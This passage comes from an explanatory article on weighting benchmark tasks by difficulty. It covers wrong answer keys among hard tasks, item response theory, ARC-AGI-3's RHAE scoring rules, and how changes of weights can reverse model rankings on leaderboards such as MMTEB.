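| Mixtral 8x22B | 92 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 86 |

The gap between Mistral 7B and GPT-4o grows from 16 points to 40. Etzine and colleagues divide the gap by the stronger model's score, so they report it as growing from 17% to 46.8%. By the same measure, the range rises from 41.2% to 61.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only from 23.3% to 25.2% on MMLU, where the models succeed in similar patterns across the categories. Llama 3.1 8B also overtakes Mixtral 8x7B on TruthfulQA.

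Part of this separation is built into the method. The questions with the most weight are ones that Mistral 7B failed, which lowers its score, and that score is the bottom of the range. When Etzine and colleagues added a weaker model, Qwen2-1.5B, it scored 51 against Mistral 7B's 50, although its ordinary accuracy was 71% against 79%. They acknowledge that this is higher than Qwen2-1.5B deserves, and recommend using the weakest model under comparison as the baseline, provided that it isn't too weak. The range also depends on the upper limit for weights. Raising it from 2 to 5 increased the range on ARC-Challenge to about 55%.

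A wider spread doesn't necessarily make models easier to tell apart, because concentrating the weight on fewer questions also increases random error. A common approximation for the effective number of questions is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each question. For ARC-Challenge this gives about 290 of the 1,166 questions, which roughly doubles the standard error. Much of the 2.5-fold increase in the gap is therefore a change of scale. The experiments also don't test whether EMDM predicts performance outside the benchmark better than ordinary accuracy does.

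### Wrong answer keys among the hardest tasks

A model may fail a task because the task is hard or because its answer key is wrong, and extra weight increases the effect of both kinds of failure on the score. Suppose that three of the 10 hard tasks in the invented benchmark have wrong answer keys. A model that answered every task correctly would score 97 with pooling, 90 with equal levels and 80 with the solving-time weights.

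Failure-based weights can be worse, because faulty tasks keep their weight as models improve while sound tasks lose theirs. In the last row of the first table, the newer models fail 30% of hard tasks. Three faulty tasks that every model fails could alone produce that rate. If each task were weighted separately, those three would make up half of the composite score, and a model that solved every sound task would score 50.

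*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often this happens in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that people have relabelled twice. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all validation images, but for 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. These figures imply that the universally failed images include about 21% of the mislabelled images and under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the universally failed images were the kind that a builder who filters for difficulty is looking for, with a single, correctly labelled object and no classifier naming anything in the picture.

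Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found even higher rates in expert-level questions. Physicists examined 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, taken from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The question or reference solution was defective in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in four, and the model was wrong in eight. Removing the defective questions and correcting the grading raised the model's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%. On three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, the model was wrong in only four of the 152 questions it had failed on every attempt. Some graders had rejected correct formulas because they were written in a different form from the reference.

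Land and Bikel found the same pattern in seven benchmarks, most of which test models that judge answers. On 27 tasks, every generative model in their panel disagreed with the answer key. Land and Bikel inspected these tasks and judged 22 of the keys wrong and the other five matters of taste. Older benchmarks that models have nearly solved have similar problems. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) attributes most of the models' errors on most of the benchmarks it examined to wrong labels or bad questions, though the share ranged from zero to 93%.

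Hard tasks have more labelling errors in some benchmarks but not in others. Land and Bikel's statistical test flagged 32% of the hard tier of RM-Bench's chat section as probably mislabelled, against 15% of the easy tier and 13% of the normal one. Many answers labelled correct in the hard tier are so condensed that the longer answer labelled wrong is more useful. In a multiple-choice version of MATH, a set of competition problems, the test flagged under 1% of tasks at every difficulty level.

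ImageNet-A is another exception. Its builders collected photographs that a classifier got wrong and had people select those with a single clear object. An annotator in Guo's study judged 10% of its labels to be wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet as a whole. The human check may have removed many errors. The filter was also unusual because it let the classifier choose from only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Guo found that such filters collect fewer errors than others of the same strictness.

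A benchmark builder who wants to give hard tasks more weight should first check the answer keys of the tasks with the most weight, especially if the difficulty ratings are based on model failures.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task from the same table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of solving task i is

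P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − bᵢ))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and bᵢ is the task's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal.

The weights follow from the likelihood, which measures how well a value of θ explains the answers. Let xᵢ be 1 if the AI model solves task i and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithm of the likelihood is

θ Σxᵢ − Σbᵢxᵢ − Σ log(1 + e^(θ − bᵢ))

Only the first term contains both the ability θ and the answers, and it depends on the answers only through the number of solved tasks. Once the difficulties are known, this number therefore holds all the information the answers give about ability. Two AI models that solve 60 tasks on the same test get the same estimate, even if one of them solved harder tasks, because that one must also have failed easier tasks. A, with 70 solved tasks, ranks above B, with 67.

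The two-parameter model adds a discrimination aᵢ for each task, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))

The first term of the log-likelihood becomes θ Σaᵢxᵢ, so each solved task now counts in proportion to its discrimination, and its difficulty still doesn't affect its weight. If three tasks have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, for example, solving the third adds four times as much to the sum as solving the first.

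| Task | Discrimination | Difficulty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2 | 1/7 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 2/7 |
| Third | 2 | −1 | 4/7 |

An AI model that solves only the third task, the easiest, scores 4/7, or 57%. A model that solves only the two harder tasks scores 3/7, or 43%. Their ability estimates are −0.45 and −0.89, respectively. If the first and third tasks swap difficulties, the estimates rise to 1.74 and 1.23, but the model that solves only the third task still ranks higher.

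Guessing can even reduce the weight of hard tasks. Suppose a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options. Adding a 25% guessing rate to the two-parameter model changes the weight of a correct answer to aᵢK / (0.25 + 0.75K), where K is the chance that the model knows the answer. With a discrimination of 1, the weight is 0.8 if K is 50%, but only 0.17 if K is 5%, because a correct answer is then probably a lucky guess.

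A task's difficulty affects how much it can reveal about a particular model. In the two-parameter model, a task's information about ability is aᵢ²P(1 − P), which is highest when P, the chance of success, is 50%. A task that a model solves 1% of the time provides about 4% of that maximum. Rodriguez and colleagues saw this effect when they tried to reproduce the full public leaderboard ranking for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with 11,873 questions, from a small selection of its questions. Choosing the hardest questions worked worse than choosing at random, while choosing those with the highest discrimination worked better.

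Discrimination also gives some protection against wrong answer keys. A wrong key tends to give a task negative discrimination, meaning that weak models solve it more often than strong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 questions and found many more errors among those with negative discrimination, although the three annotators agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. Difficulty weights would make many such tasks count more. But if every model fails a task, the data can't show whether it separates strong models from weak ones.

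These results depend on two assumptions. First, all models must take the same tasks, because otherwise a model could get a high count from an easy selection. This problem also arises for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Second, results must reflect a single underlying ability. In both the Rasch and two-parameter models, the abler AI model has the better chance on every task, as long as no discrimination is negative. A does better than B on easy tasks and worse on hard ones, which doesn't fit unless the reversal is due to chance, as it might be with only 10 hard tasks. If the reversal is real, a single ability score for each model can't explain it. Rodriguez and colleagues also fitted a version with several abilities.

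Discrimination weights share a weakness with failure-based weights because both depend on which models were tested. A task that separated models well in 2021 may not separate current models at all.

### Weights that express value

Item response theory gives the best weights for estimating ability, but an evaluator may have another purpose. Mishra and Arunkumar argue that the ranking of models like A and B should depend on the application. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) argues more generally that no single leaderboard ranking can suit all users, because their preferences differ.

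A company that already has software to fix routine bugs can reasonably leave them out of its evaluation and weight the hard ones heavily, even if an unweighted count better estimates general ability. ARC-AGI-3's builders can likewise choose level weights based on what they want to reward. Like any weights, these have to be justified by the target mix of tasks.

Weights can also influence what developers work on. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, analyse this with a model from economics. A benchmark designer publishes the weights, and an AI lab then decides how much to spend on improving each task. The lab wants a high score but dislikes cost and risk. For a single task, the weight that gives society the greatest net benefit is

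v = w × x / (x + rs)

where w is the social value of progress on the task, x is how readily spending produces progress, s is the random variation in results and r is the lab's aversion to risk. Unlike the weights in a composite score, these don't have to add up to one.

Difficulty matters in this formula only if it affects the other quantities. With w = 1 and rs = 1, a task gets a weight of 0.9 if spending helps a lot (x = 9) and 0.1 if it barely helps (x = 1/9). A hard task should therefore count heavily if it is valuable and labs can make progress on it, but rewarding labs for a task they can't improve on does little good.

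Haupt and colleagues estimated value, improvability and variation separately for tasks from OLMES, a collection that includes MMLU and other older benchmarks. For value, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over parts of their jobs and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model matched the benchmark tasks to types of work. Weighted by importance, only 6% of the matches were to work where the survey showed demand for both automation and assistance. In a sample of 317 tasks, each of the 52 mathematics tasks was worth less by both measures than at least one general-knowledge task.

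To measure improvability, Haupt and colleagues compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with different amounts of training. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve 50.3% of tasks, reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35.4%, and more pretraining for 14.3%. Tasks in the pretraining group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those in the fine-tuning group. Equal weights would therefore encourage labs to concentrate on tasks that fine-tuning can improve cheaply. To measure random variation, they compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed. After adjusting for difficulty, they found about three times as much variation on HellaSwag, whose wrong answers were designed to fool models, as on MMLU.

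The evidence for the formula's inputs is preliminary. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the survey leaves out consumers, students and anyone else affected by AI. Haupt and colleagues also don't combine the three estimates into a recommended set of weights. Doing so would require setting a value for the labs' risk aversion and choosing whether to measure social value by automation or assistance.

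## How ARC-AGI-3 weights its levels

ARC-AGI-3 uses difficulty weights to reward progress to the later stages of an unfamiliar game. The benchmark has 135 small games, which an agent plays on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. Each level is one stage of a game and counts as a single task, and the agent has to complete it before playing the next.

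*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). The score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many people need when they play the same game for the first time. An action is a key press or click that the agent sends to the game. Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count.

### From actions to a score

The calculation has five steps:

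1. Set a human baseline for each level. Members of the public play each game once. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the upper median, which is third place out of four or five.
2. Divide the baseline by the agent's number of actions and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.
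3. Limit the score for any level to 115%.
4. Average the levels of each game, using the level numbers as weights. The game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.
5. Take the unweighted mean over all games.

For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the level score Sₗ and the game score E are

Sₗ = min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²)

E = min( Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l , Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l × Sₗ / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l )

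where hₗ is the human baseline for level l and aₗ is the agent's number of actions.

The limit in step 3 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. Without it, an agent that found a 2-action exploit on a 20-action level would score 10,000% for that level. The limit in step 4 allows fast play on one level to make up for slow play on another, but not for an unfinished level.

The text of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give 115% as the maximum score for a level. However, the paper's formula applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, so a level could score up to 132%. Later papers that follow the official scorer, including *Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026) and *VISTA* (2026), apply the limit after squaring.

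The order of squaring and capping matters only for agents that use at least 7% fewer actions than the baseline. Suppose an agent reaches the capped score on the first four levels of a five-level game. It can still score 100% for the game if it takes up to 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level under the official scorer, or up to 68% more under the paper's formula.

### Weighted and unweighted completion

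An agent that plays exactly at the human baseline gets a game score equal to the weighted share of levels it completes. The table compares this score with the unweighted share in a five-level game to show the effect of the weights.

| Levels completed | Weighted share | Unweighted share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

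The weighted share is k(k + 1) / (n(n + 1)), which equals the unweighted share k/n multiplied by (k + 1)/(n + 1). The two shares differ most for agents that complete about half of a game's levels, and they are equal for agents that complete all of them.

The paper uses five levels in its formula and examples, but the 25 public games have six to ten each. The last level makes up 28.6% of the score in a six-level game and 18.2% in a ten-level game. Since all games count equally, the last level of a shorter game contributes more to the total score.

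Agents cannot skip levels, so if two agents play one game at the human baseline, the one that completes more levels scores higher under any positive weights. Over several games, the weights can change which of two such agents scores higher. Suppose two games have five levels each. One agent completes all of the first game and none of the second, while another completes three levels of each. The first agent scores 50% with or without level weights. The second scores 60% if levels count equally and 40% if each level is weighted by its number. Weighting levels by number therefore favours agents that finish some games over agents that get partway through many.

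### Why the designers chose these weights

The first level of each game is a tutorial that shows the player how the game responds. The designers accept that an agent may occasionally complete it by chance. In one public game, ls20, random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning it. The designers tested later levels with up to a million random steps and required that random play win none of these levels. Later levels also combine mechanics from earlier ones, so an agent needs a fuller understanding of the game to complete them.

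The weights greatly reduce the credit for tutorials. An agent that completed only the first level of each of the 25 public games, at the human baseline, would score 3.5%, compared with 14% if all levels within a game had equal weight.

The designers compared actions level by level for a separate reason, to keep long levels from dominating the score. In the game vc33, people take about 50 actions on level 6 and fewer than five on level 1. If the score were the total human actions divided by the agent's total, long levels would dominate it as large levels dominate a pooled average, and a small inefficiency on level 6 could outweigh everything the agent did on level 1. Level scores also show where an agent is weak.

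These are good reasons to give tutorials less weight, but they don't determine how much less. Weights of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1 would remove the tutorial and treat the other levels equally. An agent that completed the first three of five levels at the human baseline would then score 50%, compared with 40% under the official weights. Weighting each level by its number is simple, but it assumes difficulty rises in equal steps, like the difficulty tiers of other benchmarks.

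### The effect of squaring

Low RHAE scores often result more from the squared ratio than from the level weights. An agent that completes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, whatever the level weights. With the plain ratio, it would score 50%. The designers considered this too generous and squared the ratio to separate near-human play more clearly from much slower play.

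Squaring can give an agent that finishes a game a lower score than one that doesn't. The next table compares an agent that completes four of five levels at the human baseline with one that completes all five using 1.3 times the baseline number of actions.

| Scoring rule | Four levels at the baseline | Five levels with 1.3 times the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Completion only, equal weights | 80% | 100% |
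| Completion only, level weights | 66.7% | 100% |
| Plain ratio, equal weights | 80% | 76.9% |
| Plain ratio, level weights | 66.7% | 76.9% |
| Squared ratio, equal weights | 80% | 59.2% |
| Squared ratio, level weights (RHAE) | 66.7% | 59.2% |

The level weights help the agent that finishes, because they lower the other agent's score by 13.3 points. But squaring lowers the finishing agent's score by 17.7 points, which puts it behind. To stay ahead under RHAE, it could use at most about 22% more actions than the human baseline.

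If an agent is equally efficient on all the levels it completes, the two effects multiply. Replacing equal weights with level weights multiplies its score by (k + 1)/(n + 1), and squaring the ratio multiplies it by h/a. For example, an agent that completes three of five levels with twice as many actions as a human would score 30% with equal weights and the unsquared ratio. Level weights alone would lower this to 20%, squaring alone to 15%, and both together to 10%.

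*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) tested an agent that writes and corrects a program describing each game. With GPT-5.5 as its language model, the agent completed 176 of the 183 levels in the public set, finished 21 of the 25 games and scored 84.3%. The seven missing levels must be the last ones of the other four games. By a rough estimate, weighting the levels instead of counting them equally lowered the score by two to three points, whichever games those were. Taking more actions than the human baseline lowered it by another 8 to 11 points, and squaring can account for up to about half of that.

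### Criticisms of the metric

Critics object that RHAE gives too little credit for play below the human standard. A level that takes five times the human actions earns only 4%, and the early levels, where a weak agent is most likely to succeed, have the least weight. The scores of weak agents therefore cluster near zero. This is a drawback for tracking early progress, but it matters less for the foundation's stated aim of measuring the remaining gap between AI and human learning.

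The name of the scale can also mislead, because a typical person doesn't score 100%. The baseline for a level includes only the people who completed it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, April 2026) lists the levels that people reached in the public games. Five of these games had exactly ten players each, and the list covers all of them. All ten finished r11l, but only three finished ka59. Across the five games, players completed an average of 71.5% of the levels, or 66.8% with the level weights. The average player could therefore have scored at most about 67%, even if they never used more actions than the baseline.

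The baseline is also least reliable for the levels with the highest weights. Two of 12 players finished sp80, so the baseline for its last level is the slower finisher's action count. That level makes up 28.6% of the game's score.

When the foundation tests expensive models, it limits costs by stopping an agent that has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. This adds a further penalty, because the agent then cannot play the later levels. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that slow would score almost nothing on the level anyway. But if an agent needed six times the human actions to understand level 1 and then played the other four at the baseline, it would score 93.5% without the cut-off and zero with it.

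Critics also point out that RHAE doesn't show how many levels an agent solved. In a five-level game, a score of 25% could mean that the agent solved all five levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline, or three levels with about 1.26 times as many. Courtis and colleagues avoid this problem by listing the number of completed levels beside each score. In their comparison, Continual Harness completed 86 levels and scored 22.2%, while DreamTeam completed 98 and scored 38.1%. DreamTeam completed 14% more levels, but its score was 72% higher. *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions, which distinguishes runs with the same RHAE.

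### The April 2026 change

On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the human baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player and raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%.

ARC Prize gave a reason for each change. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline close to the best human run rewarded luck. Under the old limit, a player who was slightly slow on one level could not score 100% for the game, even if they beat the baseline by a wide margin on every other level.

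ARC Prize put the overall effect at 0.5 percentage points for both humans and AI. The effect on a particular agent depends on its score, because raising every baseline by 10% raises each level score by 21%, as long as the score stays below the limit. An agent at 0.5% would gain 0.1 points, while an agent at 40% could gain about 8.

In practice, the baseline rule stayed the same for levels that only two or three people completed, because the upper median is then the second-best player. According to published completion counts, this applies to the last level of five public games, including sp80.

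ARC Prize's changelog lists new versions of 15 games on the same day as the new formula. Sarafian and colleagues found that the total human baseline for these games rose by 11.3%, from 9,215 to 10,253 actions. They treat a higher baseline as a sign of a harder game, though it also lets an agent use more actions for the same score. Their agent, DreamTeam, beat an older published result by 2.3 points across all 25 games, but by 3.4 points on the ten unchanged games. They conclude that scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable.

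### Witness: five levels or twenty

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much an aggregate score depends on where the weighted levels end. Its benchmark has 17 private puzzle games, each with 20 levels, in which an agent draws a path through a grid under hidden rules. The first five levels introduce the rules on small grids, and most of the difficulty in the remaining 15 comes from planning longer paths.

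Ning and colleagues use the RHAE formula with a different human baseline, the average of successful plays by team members who had not seen the rules. They calculate one score over the first five levels and another over all 20. Each model played every game five times, which gives 85 runs and 1,700 chances to complete a level.

| Model | Score on first 5 levels | Score on all 20 levels | Levels completed | Runs that finished the game |
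|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable-5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 414 | 2 |
| Opus-5 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 405 | 2 |
| GPT-6-Astra-Pro | 29.8 | 12.8 | 399 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.6 | 11.3 | 389 | 10 |

Anthropic's Fable-5 leads on the first five levels and completes the most levels overall, but comes last of these four models on the 20-level score, mostly because of the weights. Over 20 levels, the first five carry only 7% of the weight and the last five carry 43%. A finished game can add up to 1.2 points to a model's score, so the ten finished runs could account for nearly all of GPT-6-Astra-Pro's 12.8 points.

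The two OpenAI models' lead on the longer score may depend on only a few games. With five attempts at each game, all ten finished runs could come from only two of the 17 games. The published standard deviations, between 0.9 and 2.7 points for these models, measure variation between repeated runs on the same games, so they don't show whether the result would hold for new games.

Ning and colleagues also recalculated the scores without the limits on level and game scores. On the first five levels, GPT-6-Astra-Pro then scored 224.1 and Fable-5 scored 156.3. A few levels had a large effect on these averages because a model solved them with far fewer actions than people did. The limits therefore affect the ranking too, even when the weights stay the same.

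### Current scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the four frontier models on its leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was still only 7.78% in July.

Much of the later rise came from a change in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a harness that lets a model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. No frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level of the game cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. Solving only the first of six levels earns at most 4.8%, while solving all six can earn 100%.

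ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses longer conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both on the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Its best result, at a lower effort setting, was 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. RHAE is capped at 100%, so it can show almost no further improvement.

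*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter and scored about 30 points lower without it. At 100%, the level weights hardly matter, because the model completes every level at about the human baseline or better.

The weights still matter for the systems in the foundation's annual competition, which run without internet access on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, running an open-source language model on one graphics card for nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a level-weighted competition score of 16.53 on hidden games and unweighted efficiency percentages on public games.

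## When a change of weights reverses a ranking

In a ranking reversal, two models change places because the weights changed, while their results stayed the same. For example, Model A leads Model B by 70 to 67 when the levels are pooled, but trails by 50 to 56.7 when the levels are weighted equally. Whether two models can change places depends on how their pass rates compare on each level.

### The reversal condition

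Let dₖ be A's pass rate on level k minus B's. Both composite scores use the same weights, so

A's lead = Σ wₖdₖ

A change of weights can reverse the ranking of models A and B only if each scores higher than the other on at least one level. If A scores at least as high as B on every level, A's weighted average cannot be lower than B's, because weights are never negative. If each model leads on at least one level, an evaluator can put either one ahead by giving nearly all the weight to a level where it leads.

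A is 10 points ahead of B on easy tasks, level with it on medium ones and 30 points behind on hard ones, so

A's lead = 10 × (weight of easy level) − 30 × (weight of hard level)

The order flips when the easy level's weight falls below three times the hard level's.

| Weights | Easy level's weight divided by hard level's | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk's requests | 16 | 80 | 73.5 | +6.5 |
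| Pooled average | 6 | 70 | 67 | +3 |
| Square-root weights | 2.4 | 61.2 | 62.3 | −1.1 |
| Authors' tiers, applied to tasks | 2 | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| Equal-level average | 1 | 50 | 56.7 | −6.7 |
| Weights 1, 2 and 3, applied to levels | 0.33 | 36.7 | 50 | −13.3 |

Counting tasks gives the same threshold. A solves six more easy tasks than B but three fewer hard ones, so B leads whenever one hard task counts for more than two easy ones. The medium level doesn't affect which one leads, but giving it more weight shrinks the lead because less weight is left for the other two levels.

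The formula also shows how far the weights have to move. Shifting some weight from the easy level to the hard one changes A's lead by 40 points times the share of weight moved, because A goes from 10 points ahead to 30 behind on that share. A's pooled lead of 3 points disappears after a shift of 7.5% of the total weight. For any two models, moving a share t of the weight can change the lead by at most

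t × (largest dₖ − smallest dₖ)

A reader with the results for each level can use this limit to check a published ranking. If the lead is larger than the limit, no shift of that size can reverse the ranking.

With three or more models, a model can beat each of the others on some level and still not rank first under any weighting. Suppose a benchmark has two levels. One model scores 90% and 20%, another scores 20% and 90%, and a third scores 50% on both. The third model beats each of the others on one level, but whatever the weights, the better of the other two has a composite score of at least 55%, so the third model never comes first.

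Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, studied a similar question with a voting rule. Each task counts as a vote for the better of two systems, in proportion to the task's weight, and a system wins if it beats or ties with every rival. Rofin and colleagues used linear programming to search for weights that would make a given system the winner. Such weights existed for only 9 of 97 systems on the language benchmark GLUE and for 10 of 22 on its harder successor, SuperGLUE.

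One of those ten was T5, which ranks first if two of SuperGLUE's scores get half the weight each and the others get none. Few users would want those weights. A more useful test is whether a model can rank first with weights that resemble a user's actual workload.

### Sampling error in the two leads

A reversal may also be due to chance. The formula for the standard error of a weighted score also gives the standard error of one model's lead over another if we add the two models' variances on each level. The table applies the formula to the invented benchmark's 100 tasks and to a 1,000-task version with the same proportions and pass rates.

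| Rule | A's lead | Standard error, 100 tasks | 95% interval, 100 tasks | 95% interval, 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | +3 | 5.8 | −8.3 to +14.3 | −0.6 to +6.6 |
| Equal-level average | −6.7 | 7.7 | −21.8 to +8.5 | −11.5 to −1.9 |

With 100 tasks, both intervals include zero, so neither lead is clear. With 1,000 tasks, B's equal-level lead is clear but A's pooled lead isn't. Establishing A's pooled lead at the 95% level would take about 1,420 tasks.

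The results on single levels are just as uncertain. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 13 points for A's 10-point advantage on the easy level and about 36 points for B's 30-point advantage on the hard level. One of the models could be better on both levels, in which case no weights would reverse their true order. With 1,000 tasks, the margins shrink to 4 and 11 points, so an evaluator could be confident that the ranking depends on the weights, even without knowing which model leads in the pooled average.

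These figures are calculated as if the two models' results were independent. But both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, which makes the estimate of the difference between them more precise. If their successes overlapped as much as the pass rates allow, the standard errors with 100 tasks would fall to 2.7 and 5.0 points. Even then, neither lead would be clear with 100 tasks, but both would be with 1,000. An evaluator who has the results for each task should therefore compare the models task by task.

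### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox also reverses a ranking, but for a different reason. A model that scores higher on every level scores lower overall. This can happen only if the models took different mixes of tasks, and it cannot happen when the same level weights are used for both models.

Suppose model C does better than A on all three levels, but its developer tested it mostly on hard tasks.

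| Level | A's results | A's pass rate | C's results | C's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 54 of 60 | 90% | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Medium | 15 of 30 | 50% | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Hard | 1 of 10 | 10% | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| All tasks | 70 of 100 | 70% | 47 of 100 | 47% |

C's overall pass rate is 23 points lower than A's because C took a harder test. With A's mix of tasks, C would have scored 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 77, which is 7 points higher than A and 30 points higher than C's actual score.

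The evaluator can fix this by applying the same weights to both models. C will come out ahead under any set of weights, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide which set is best. A reversal like that of A and B can't be fixed this way, because each ranking is correct for the weights that produced it.

Missing results make the paradox possible. If an evaluator drops crashed runs and one model crashes mostly on hard tasks, that model is scored on an easier test. VALUE, a benchmark for understanding video and language, has human results for only six of its 11 tasks, so averaging the available scores would compare people and models on different tasks. Rofin and colleagues instead compared each pair of entries on the tasks where both had scores, and by that method the human baseline beat every model.

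### Reversals on an embedding leaderboard

Text-embedding models turn a passage into a list of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 500 tests of such models in over 250 languages. It calls each dataset a task and groups the tasks into categories such as retrieval and classification. It publishes a mean over tasks, which is a pooled average of datasets, and a mean over categories, which is an equal-level average. It also gives a Borda rank, which depends on a model's place on each task rather than its score.

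Enevoldsen and colleagues report all three measures for 12 models on a multilingual, a European and an Indic benchmark. Twelve models make 66 pairs on each benchmark, or 198 comparisons across the three. The two means order the models differently in only two comparisons, both on the Indic benchmark. The Borda rank and the mean over tasks order them differently in six. The table shows some of the models involved.

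| Benchmark | Model | Mean over tasks | Mean over categories | Borda rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic | GritLM-7B | 60.2 | 58.0 | 5 |
| Indic | e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 60.0 | 58.4 | 6 |
| Indic | LaBSE | 61.9 | 59.7 | 7 |
| Indic | all-mpnet-base | 33.6 | 22.6 | 10 |
| Indic | all-MiniLM-L12 | 33.1 | 23.2 | 11 |
| Multilingual | multilingual-mpnet-base | 52.0 | 51.1 | 6 |
| Multilingual | multilingual-e5-small | 55.5 | 55.2 | 7 |

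GritLM-7B ranks above e5-mistral-7b-instruct by the mean over tasks but below it by the mean over categories. Classification accounts for 13 of the 23 Indic tasks, and GritLM-7B leads there by 0.4 points. e5-mistral-7b-instruct leads by 5.2 points in pair classification and 4.7 in clustering, which have one task each. Averaging over categories instead of tasks cuts the weight of classification from 57% to 14% and raises the weight of each single-task category from 4% to 14%. The other pair that the two means rank differently is all-mpnet-base and all-MiniLM-L12. For both pairs, the differences in the means are between 0.2 and 0.6 points, too small to matter to most users.

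The disagreements with the Borda rank can be larger. On the multilingual benchmark, multilingual-e5-small is about 4 points ahead of multilingual-mpnet-base by both means but one place behind it by Borda rank. On the Indic benchmark, LaBSE is ahead of GritLM-7B by both means but two places behind it by Borda rank. LaBSE's advantage comes largely from leads of 16 points in matching translated sentences and 26 points in judging similarity. A larger lead raises a model's mean, but its Borda rank depends only on how many models it outscores on each task.

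The same kind of disagreement appears near the top of a more recent leaderboard. A model card from KaLM-Embedding, a family of text-embedding models, gives MMTEB results as of November 2025.

| Model | Borda rank | Mean over tasks | Mean over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B-2511 | 1 | 72.32 | 62.51 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 2 | 69.46 | 61.09 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 3 | 70.58 | 61.69 |

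The same model ranks first by all three measures, but llama-embed-nemotron-8b is second by Borda rank and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is second by both means. Of the two, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores higher in five of the nine categories, including retrieval and clustering, and lower in the other four.

This affects what developers can claim. In *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B*, Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues (2025) describe their model as state of the art on the MMTEB leaderboard as of 21 October 2025. If Qwen3-Embedding-8B had its November scores by then, that claim is true by Borda rank but not by either mean.

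The choice of mean also affects the scores themselves. All three models on the card score about 8 to 10 points lower by the mean over categories, partly because instruction reranking, a category where they score between 5 and 11, counts for a ninth of that mean.

### Fifteen ways to rank the same models

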